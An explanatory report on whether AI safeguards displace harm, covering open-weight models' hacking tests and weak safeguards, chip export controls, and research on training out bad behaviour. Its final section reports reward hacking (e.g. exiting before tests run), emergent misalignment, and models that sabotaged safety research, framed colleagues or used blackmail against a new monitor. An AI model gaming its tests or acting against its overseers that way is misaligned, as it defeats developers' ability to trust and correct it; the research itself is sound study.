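A lag does not show how much less harm a person could do with the substitute. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, which makes it 60 per cent as capable by that measure. But it finished the whole attack in only one of 10 attempts, while the best hosted models finished in 6 or 7, which makes it about 15 per cent as capable. In another test, models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best models gained full control of the targeted program in 20 cases on average, compared with none for Kimi K3.

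The right value of h therefore depends on whether a half-finished attack does damage. Someone who steals data at step 15 has done damage without reaching step 32, but a ransomware gang that has to control the whole network before it can demand money gets nothing from an attack that stalls halfway.

It also depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is about the chance that one of the best hosted models has in a single attempt. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack costs about $85 with either of two versions of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the simulated network has no defenders, and failed attempts have no consequences. On a real network,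 failed attempts could alert the security team before one succeeds.

In August, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, similarly concludes that open-weight models are held back more by difficulty sustaining a long operation and adapting to setbacks than by a lack of basic security knowledge. This supports the idea that the safeguards on hosted models still protect best against the most ambitious attacks.

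#### Safeguards on the substitutes

A less capable model can still be attractive if it refuses less. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which implies that they blocked some. The two evaluators' results may differ because they asked different questions or counted refusals differently.

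Z.ai put more protection on GLM-5.3. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company trained it to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that these safeguards failed in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, depending on the test, while Claude's safeguards held every time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the tests and the comparison. But AISI and CAISI also found that safeguards on recent Chinese open-weight models did little to prevent hacking tasks.

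Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user refused by one company may therefore find a more permissive hosted model without downloading anything. But xAI and Google can fix a weakness for all their users, whereas Z.ai cannot change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

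### Is withholding dangerous models futile?

In tests, open-weight models trail hosted ones by three to seven months, and the gap varies by task, so the most advanced capabilities are not openly available. Still, each strong open-weight model revives the argument that restricting hosted models is pointless. After the release of GLM-5.2, SecureWorld's *Alert* quoted John Gallagher, a vice-president at the security company Viakoo, as saying that "the most advanced AI capability is available to all".

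Safeguards on hosted models would be futile only if the people who do nearly all of the harm switched to open-weight models, and those models served them almost as well. A small obstacle sometimes stops people from switching. For example, few customers of the DDoS-for-hire service vDOS switched from PayPal to Bitcoin. Running a large open-weight model is also harder than opening an app. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, far too many for an ordinary laptop. But people can rent a large enough computer or pay a company to run the model, so its size will not hold back a well-funded group.

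Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues instead that the harm would be tolerable even if everyone had the model. In early October 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which was about as good at hacking as Mythos, had been available for over a month with little publicly visible effect.

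Within weeks, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and now doubts that "fine" is the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

October's disclosures are hard to interpret. They show that people are finding more flaws, but a disclosed flaw is one that somebody reported, often so the software's maker could fix it. It is also unclear how many of the finders used GLM-5.3 rather than a hosted model.

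The defenders' head start also weakens Lambert's original comparison. When people got GLM-5.3 in August, defenders had already been using Mythos for more than four months to find and fix flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. A quiet September may mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that the head start worked.

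GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker than Mythos. Fasano and colleagues treat the two as broadly similar because both can build complete attacks without human help. But Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models from six to seven months before its release. That would be January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos.

### What a few months' delay is worth

In the invented example, if the open-weight model is half as useful for five months and then catches up, an average of 52.5 per cent of the benefit remains over the first year. If the lag is only three months, the average is 47.5 per cent. Shortening the lag by two months lowers the average by five percentage points, much less than the 20-point drop if 80 people instead of 60 switched to an equally useful model.

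By the time the open-weight substitute catches up with a hosted model, the developer will usually have released a stronger one. If the lag stays constant, safeguards on the newest hosted model can keep preventing harm indefinitely. But the harm people can do with open-weight models still grows as those models improve. Total misuse could therefore rise even if the safeguards remained as effective as ever, compared with having none.

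Delay is more useful if defenders use the time to make later attacks less harmful. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can't exploit a vulnerability once it is fixed, whichever model they use. But the number found is a poor measure of the benefit, because some flaws are trivial and some fixes take months to reach users.

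Publishing a fix can even help attackers until users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model could identify the flaw that a fix repaired and build an attack on browsers that did not yet have the fix. This worked against six recent releases. A four-month head start is therefore worth less if software makers publish fixes well before they deliver them.

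### Protecting the targets of attack

Faster updates would protect Firefox users against attacks by GLM-5.3, Mythos or a human expert. The main advantage of defending the targets instead of controlling the models is that attackers gain nothing by switching to another model. Similarly, social media platforms could remove the accounts used in the campaign against Takaichi without knowing which model had written the posts.

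Attackers can still choose a different target. Hackers may turn from organisations with well-maintained software to those that update slowly, as car thieves turned to older cars without steering locks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

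Clem Delangue disagrees. He runs Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. He argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to a few companies with closed models.

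Their argument shows that the formula leaves out attacks that legitimate defenders fail to prevent if a safeguard blocks them as well as attackers. These attacks count against the safeguard even if no attacker switches models. Hosted services can reduce this problem by checking who their customers are. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that lets verified security workers do tasks the company would otherwise block. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may not know about the programme or qualify for it, and could get GLM-5.3 without anyone's approval.

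How far protecting targets can replace restricting models also depends on the kind of harm. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The argument for relying on defence is therefore weaker for biological weapons than for hacking.

### Measures that could help beyond one service

When a company bans a user or group, it can warn others. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. If a second developer recognises the same group and bans it, the first company's work has prevented harm on a service it does not control, which is an example of diffusion of benefits. A warning cannot stop anyone from running a downloaded model, but it can help potential victims if it identifies the web addresses or malicious programs that the group uses. Developers that share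 warnings would also learn how often banned users turn up elsewhere, which would provide some of the missing evidence on displacement.

Other developers may copy a precaution, as other governments copied the EU's carbon market. Z.ai used a shorter version of Anthropic's approach to Mythos when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights, which left little time to repair software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

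Governments could make such precautions more uniform, but rules for hosted models alone might increase displacement to open-weight models. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models covers some hosted models but, so far, apparently no open-weight ones. No equivalent of the EU's carbon border charge offsets the cost difference between a model with strong safeguards and one without.

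Developers of open-weight models could instead leave dangerous material, such as detailed methods for making a virus more infectious, out of the training data. Filtering is meant to keep this information out of the model, and therefore out of every copy, whereas a refusal only withholds information the model already contains. AISI lists training as one stage at which developers might reduce the risks of open-weight models, but cautions that no current approach guarantees safety.

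Filtering training data is probably better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw in a program as to exploit it. It should also hinder novices more than experts, who already have much of the missing information. If one developer filters its data and another releases an equally capable model trained on everything, people who want the dangerous material will choose the second. Older, unfiltered models will also stay in circulation, but they should become worse substitutes as the best models improve.

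## Restricting AI chips and development in one country

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit the computing power those companies can use. It requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and bans sales of the most powerful ones. The government mainly wants to keep its lead over China, rather than to make AI safer. But these export controls are the most ambitious attempt so far to hold back AI development in one country, so they are a good test of whether a restricted developer can get what it needs elsewhere.

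Chips should be easier to control than coca or downloaded software because few companies design them, even fewer can manufacture them, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. But a Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips openly can use smuggled ones, rent computers in other countries, buy chips made in China, or find ways to train models with less computing power.

### How much computing power gets through

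Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. The smuggling estimate in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimates for rented computing and for Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Avdeev (2026) reports the rented computing figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports the Huawei figures.

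| Route | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100 equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Computers rented abroad | 1 million H100 equivalents, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | 2026 |
| Chips made by Huawei | 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, about 1–2 per cent of US output | Production in 2026 |

The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip, several times as powerful as the H100. The Institute for Progress puts all the computing available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, so rented computers supply about a fifth of it. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives lower totals, 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating what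 Chinese companies need. The closeness of these two figures is only weak evidence that they are right, because the person who made the second estimate guessed a lot and already knew the first.

Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents in indictments and investigative reports, so more than half of its central estimate is undocumented. Juniewicz uses trade records as a separate check in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but $3.2 billion is a large gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

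Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces smuggled chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and describes China's ability to get them as "sustained and adaptive". Even a single company's chips can be hard to track. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

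Megaspeed's main business was renting computers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Until November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Renting was also easy because the customer needed only an internet connection.

Chinese-made chips are a much poorer substitute. According to Avdeev, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as those Nvidia ships, mainly because China is short of the fast memory such chips need. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

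#### Training with less computing

A developer can also make better use of the chips it has. Chan told a US House committee that limited computing power is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls may have eroded America's lead by forcing China to develop cheaper, open models. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In 2026, they made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there.

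That growth does not show that the controls caused the efficiency, because every developer has reason to use less computing power. With more chips, Chinese companies might have built models that were both efficient and stronger. Only the extra efficiency that the chip shortage produced counts as displacement. American developers can also copy any methods the Chinese companies publish.

A company can also save computing through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. It then benefits from computing that somebody else paid for. The Institute for Progress considers distillation a key reason Chinese models trail American ones by only about 6.5 months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. China rejects American accusations that its companies distil models maliciously.

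### The rule on rented computing

The US government has closed these routes one at a time. In November 2023 it began requiring licences for chips sent to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and in May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners.

Several events made renting chips a political issue, starting with the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable. By August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, was examining how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, according to Stanciuc's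 *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nanos and colleagues report that he has since returned.

BIS released the new rule within days, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as ensuring that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

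- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Networked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large job into small ones.
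- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule resembles the EU's plan to extend its carbon border charge from steel to products made of steel, since both try to close a gap left by an earlier measure. It has gaps too. A supplier may not know who the final customer is, although Tang reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Smuggling chips may also become more attractive now that renting them is harder. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

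The United States also loosened its controls in January 2026, when it began considering sales to China of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them because it wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

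#### Early signs of an effect

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the release was delayed. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

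These are forecasts from the rule's first week. If they are right, and each Moonshot model is still as close to the best American ones on release, the company's newest model will be three months older on average. Moonshot will fall further behind if a lack of computing power also makes each model weaker. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

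Other customers will rent the computers that Chinese companies stop renting. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching American clients, and that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. Other factors may have contributed to the fall. If chip factories are already making all they can, every chip kept from China goes to another buyer, just as oil that Europeans stop burning does when producers pump the same amount at any price. The controls would then have a leakage rate of about 100 per cent as a way to slow AI development worldwide, but the same shift would help them widen the American lead.

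### From a share to a leakage rate

The leakage rate of the controls depends partly on how much computing power China would have had without them, which nobody can observe. So the rate may not be close to half, even if almost half of China's computing power is smuggled or rented.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have about 6 times as much computing power as China in 2027, or 12 times as much if it stops smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales. If the United States has 12 units, China has 2 with these sources and 1 without them. If China would have had 6 units with no controls at all, strict controls would remove 5 and these sources would restore 1, for a leakage rate of 0.2. If China would have had only 3, strict controls would remove 2 and the rate would be 0.5. Both rates are slightly too high because licensed H200 sales are not a leak.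 They also exclude any Chinese chips that exist only because of the controls.

Huang and others argue that tighter controls will speed up China's own chip production, which would be a slower form of displacement. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give some idea of how much this could matter.

| US computing power as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
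|---|---|---|
| China rents through American companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If China's progress in making chips does not depend on American policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in either column. But if the controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, the ratio is 5 under either policy, and strict controls no longer give the United States an advantage by 2030. They would still have given it a bigger lead in the meantime.

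### Safety rules and slowdowns in one country

A country might also restrict its own developers, for example by requiring six months of safety testing before they release a model. Critics object that customers, investors and researchers would move to developers in other countries. If those developers took less care, the relative harm would be above 1, and the rule could leave the world less safe even if only part of the work moved. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem, probably more severely, because its customers can also switch to a competitor in the same country.

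Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply with the rules or evade them. The government can tolerate evasion or enforce the rules harder, and companies that find the rules too costly may leave the market. Companies can also play governments off against each other, which the researchers call regulatory arbitrage. Their account is based on a longer article, Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, which argues that governments have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which every country has different rules and companies need a separate product for each.

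#### Exporting rules through a large market

Rules set in a large market can sometimes take effect in the rest of the world. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them everywhere, because making two versions would have cost more. The EU's AI Act also applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, so a company cannot avoid it by moving to Texas.

A company can keep its products out of Europe to avoid the rules there. Lancieri and colleagues give the examples of Meta and Apple, which blamed unclear law when they held back new AI models from European users, in some cases only for a time. They also think European rules are unlikely to become a global standard in the next few years. A rule that applies when a company sells a model also cannot prevent harm from a model that the company builds and uses only internally.

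#### Moving data centres, work and people

A developer cannot easily move its data centres to escape a new law, because they need land, electricity and permits. It can rent computers abroad instead, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia and Thailand. This is direct evidence that AI work can cross borders when a government restricts it, and that the move can be large, since Megaspeed alone bought at least $4.6 billion of servers.

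The new US rule suggests how to make a restriction harder to avoid. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so customers can no longer avoid it by moving their computing to a third country. If a safety law applied to developers in the same way, a company would have to move its headquarters, and perhaps its staff, to escape it.

Researchers can move abroad more easily than facilities can. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Many have therefore changed countries before, but probably for jobs and pay. Their moves do not show that they would leave because their employer had to test its models for longer.

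Graylin and Rosenwasser's main example concerns customers. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it without worrying about borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order. The order could have influenced the release's timing and advertising, and perhaps won Z.ai some customers, but it did not move any development from America to China. The government later reversed the ban on Fable 5.

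Data centre projects may offer a better test. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. If such a law takes effect, researchers could check whether the blocked projects reappear in neighbouring states.

#### Whether other countries would follow

A country that restrains itself may persuade others to do the same, but opponents of regulation in the United States often reply that China never would. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had undergone one by the end of 2025. These assessments show that China is willing to regulate what its companies release. They are weaker evidence that China would slow down training if the United States did, since a company can pass the assessment and then train a larger model as fast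 as it can.

Export controls could instead force China to slow down. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and others who favour speed limits on the most advanced AI argue that the United States can accept such limits only if it also slows China. On this view, chip controls would limit how far a US slowdown shifts AI development to China, much as the carbon border charge limits how far a carbon price shifts emissions abroad.

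### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Some AI harms, like carbon emissions, do the same damage wherever they originate. If an AI system helped someone create a virus that caused a pandemic, people everywhere would be at risk whichever country had developed the system. But AI companies that trail the leaders often learn from them through published research and distillation, whereas a steel mill in India does not depend on copying technology from its European rivals every few months. If the leading AI companies slow down, the followers may slow down too, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Better safeguards against distillation apparently contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5, which fits this idea. A rival that is nearly level with the leader may be less likely to slow down, because it has less to copy and more to gain from overtaking.

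AI also depends on far fewer suppliers than steel or oil does. Almost anyone with a coalfield can sell coal, but a shortage of one component, fast memory, can hold back China's whole AI chip industry. Governments therefore have a better chance of stopping leakage in AI chips than in fuel.

The biggest difference is that it may matter who first fully automates recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether that developer would gain a decisive lead, as Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls fear, or whether the effects would build up gradually, as Huang and others expect.

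If being first is decisive, a low leakage rate can be misleading. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of computing power, and one country's controls keep 200 of them from a rival. Smugglers then get 20 of those units through. The leakage rate is 0.1, so by the usual formula 90 per cent of the benefit remains. The leak is 2 per cent of the world's computing power.

Now suppose all 20 units go to the rival country's leading developer, which already had 20. Having 40 units instead of 20 cuts the time it needs to build an AI system that can improve itself without human help from 12 months to 6. The leading developer in the first country could build such a system in 5 months, but wants to spend another 4 months on safety tests.

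| | Rival finishes | Leader finishes with full tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Month 12 | Month 9 | The leader is first by 3 months |
| Leak of 20 units | Month 6 | Month 9 | The rival is first by 3 months |

The leader would have to cut its tests from four months to less than one to stay ahead despite the leak. A leak that hardly changes the total can therefore make even the careful developer less safe, which has no parallel in carbon pricing. If progress is gradual, though, a three-month difference matters much less, and the 90 per cent figure is a better guide.

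A larger leak can also matter less. If 100 units went to 50 companies that each used 2 to recommend videos and products, the leakage rate would be 0.5, but neither leading developer's schedule would change. The US rule similarly exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Its limit of about 760 H100s also exempts small customers while covering any cluster large enough to train a leading model.

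## Training unwanted behaviour out of an AI model

Drug traffickers, steel companies and Chinese AI developers all look for a substitute when a government blocks their first choice. Likewise, a burglar kept out of one house still wants money. Training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks is different because it changes the model itself, perhaps including whatever made it cheat.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In fine-tuning, the algorithm usually makes the model's answers more like a set of examples. Either kind of training can also change how the model handles tasks it wasn't trained on, because the model uses the same parameters for every task.

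A high score doesn't reveal which tendency the model has acquired. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing system that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both tendencies earn the same score until somebody moves the coin. Similarly, if a developer penalises a model for rewriting tests, the training could have several results:

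- The model cheats less in general, including on tasks unlike those in training.
- It cheats less where the developer tests it, but not elsewhere.
- It stops rewriting tests, but another unwanted behaviour becomes more common.

If training reduces an unwanted behaviour in all settings, there is no displacement. The closest parallel to displacement is when training reduces one behaviour but increases another. The parallel is looser when the behaviour falls only in the tested settings, because the harm elsewhere may have been there all along. As with displacement, though, a developer who checks only those settings will overestimate the benefit.

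The nearest equivalent of an offender's motive is the reward. If a model gets full reward whenever its program passes the tests, and the developer penalises only one way of faking a pass, every other way of faking one still earns full reward. Training can reinforce those other ways only if the model sometimes tries them, much as a drug dealer forced off one corner can move to another only if there is one within reach.

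### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers first documented a rise in one fault after fixing another in image classifiers. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pasted photographs of cars onto backgrounds and added an object beside each car. The classifier had to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95 per cent of urban cars had an urban background and 95 per cent had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Similarly, most country cars had a country background, such as a forest road, and a country object, such as a cow. A classifier could therefore get most answers right from the background or the object alone, which researchers call using a shortcut.

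After ordinary training, the classifier was 97.6 per cent accurate on images that followed these patterns. The researchers then tried several ways of discouraging shortcuts. One method gives more weight to the groups of images on which the classifier does worst, but it needs labels for the background, the object or both to form those groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost when part of the image was unusual for that type of car.

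| Labels used in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels alone, the accuracy lost to an unusual background shrank by 11 points, but the accuracy lost to an unusual object grew by almost 16. Even so, the classifier did better on the hardest images, where both were unusual. Labelling both shortcuts reduced the accuracy loss in all three cases, though accuracy on ordinary images fell to 91.6 per cent.

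It is tempting to conclude that the classifier had moved its reliance from the background to the object. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the same errors can appear even if it relies on the object no more than before. In his simplified model, the classifier adds up the evidence for the right answer and subtracts the evidence against it:

score = car + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts

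The answer is right if the score is above zero. Suppose the car counts for 3, the background for 2 and the object for 4.

| Shortcut removed | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Background | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Object | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Removing the background shortcut makes the classifier wrong about cars with an unusual object, because the background no longer helps to outweigh the misleading object. But the object counts for 4 both before and after the removal, so the classifier has not shifted its reliance to the object. The score on the hardest images also improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never makes the classifier less accurate on its worst group of images. Removing the object shortcut first instead,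 which is the stronger of the two, makes every answer right.

Alavi found the same pattern of gains and losses when he trained larger neural networks on images. Real networks may also come to rely more on the remaining shortcut, so his explanation may not account for all of the errors that Li, Evtimov and colleagues found. But it suggests that a fault that appears after a repair may have been masked by the old behaviour rather than displaced by the repair. For example, a chatbot that refuses most medical questions seldom gives bad medical advice. If its developer trains it to refuse less, bad advice may become more common even if its medical knowledge hasn't changed.

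### When bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code given to users without warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training in one bad behaviour had increased several others, which is not displacement because nothing had been blocked.

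The damage can be easy to repair, at least on standard tests. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. It traced the problem to patterns of internal activity that it associates with a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the harmful training had also weakened some other internal patterns, and that strengthening them could realign the model.

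Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning on harmful examples completely changes a model's character. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured how similar each was, in the model's internal representation, to the harmful training examples. They then fine-tuned the model on those examples and rated its answers. In 12 combinations of model and training data, questions less similar to the training examples drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no such pattern.

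This resembles the finding that the benefits of crime prevention fade with distance from the treated area, except that distance here means a difference in content or format. The correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and chose the internal layer that gave the best result. However, format had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

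A repair developed on one model can harm another. Researchers extracted the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. When they suppressed that direction in a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Suppressing the direction extracted from the medical model itself reduced that model's misalignment.

#### From cheating to wider misalignment

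Insecure code is an artificial training set, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, it can make its program exit before any test has run, which a poorly designed grader counts as a pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with a version that had additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 per cent and the other version at 13.9 per cent, but calls the comparison suggestive because it covers only one family of models. Khalifa and Khan's *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a model can learn such cheating when just 1 per cent of its fine-tuning examples contain it, and then cheat more during reinforcement learning.

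In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking in the company's own programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Ordinary safety training, which mostly used chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Anyone who tested the model only in chat would have concluded the training had worked.

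A method called inoculation prompting was more reliable. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the programming tasks, but the cheating doesn't lead to wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to defy the developer when the cheating is permitted.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it had to cheat to score well. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model tried to frame a colleague or used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation prompts became more misaligned than models trained on a version of the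 tasks without the loopholes. Models trained with inoculation prompts also cheated, but scored about as low on misalignment as the models that had never learned to cheat.

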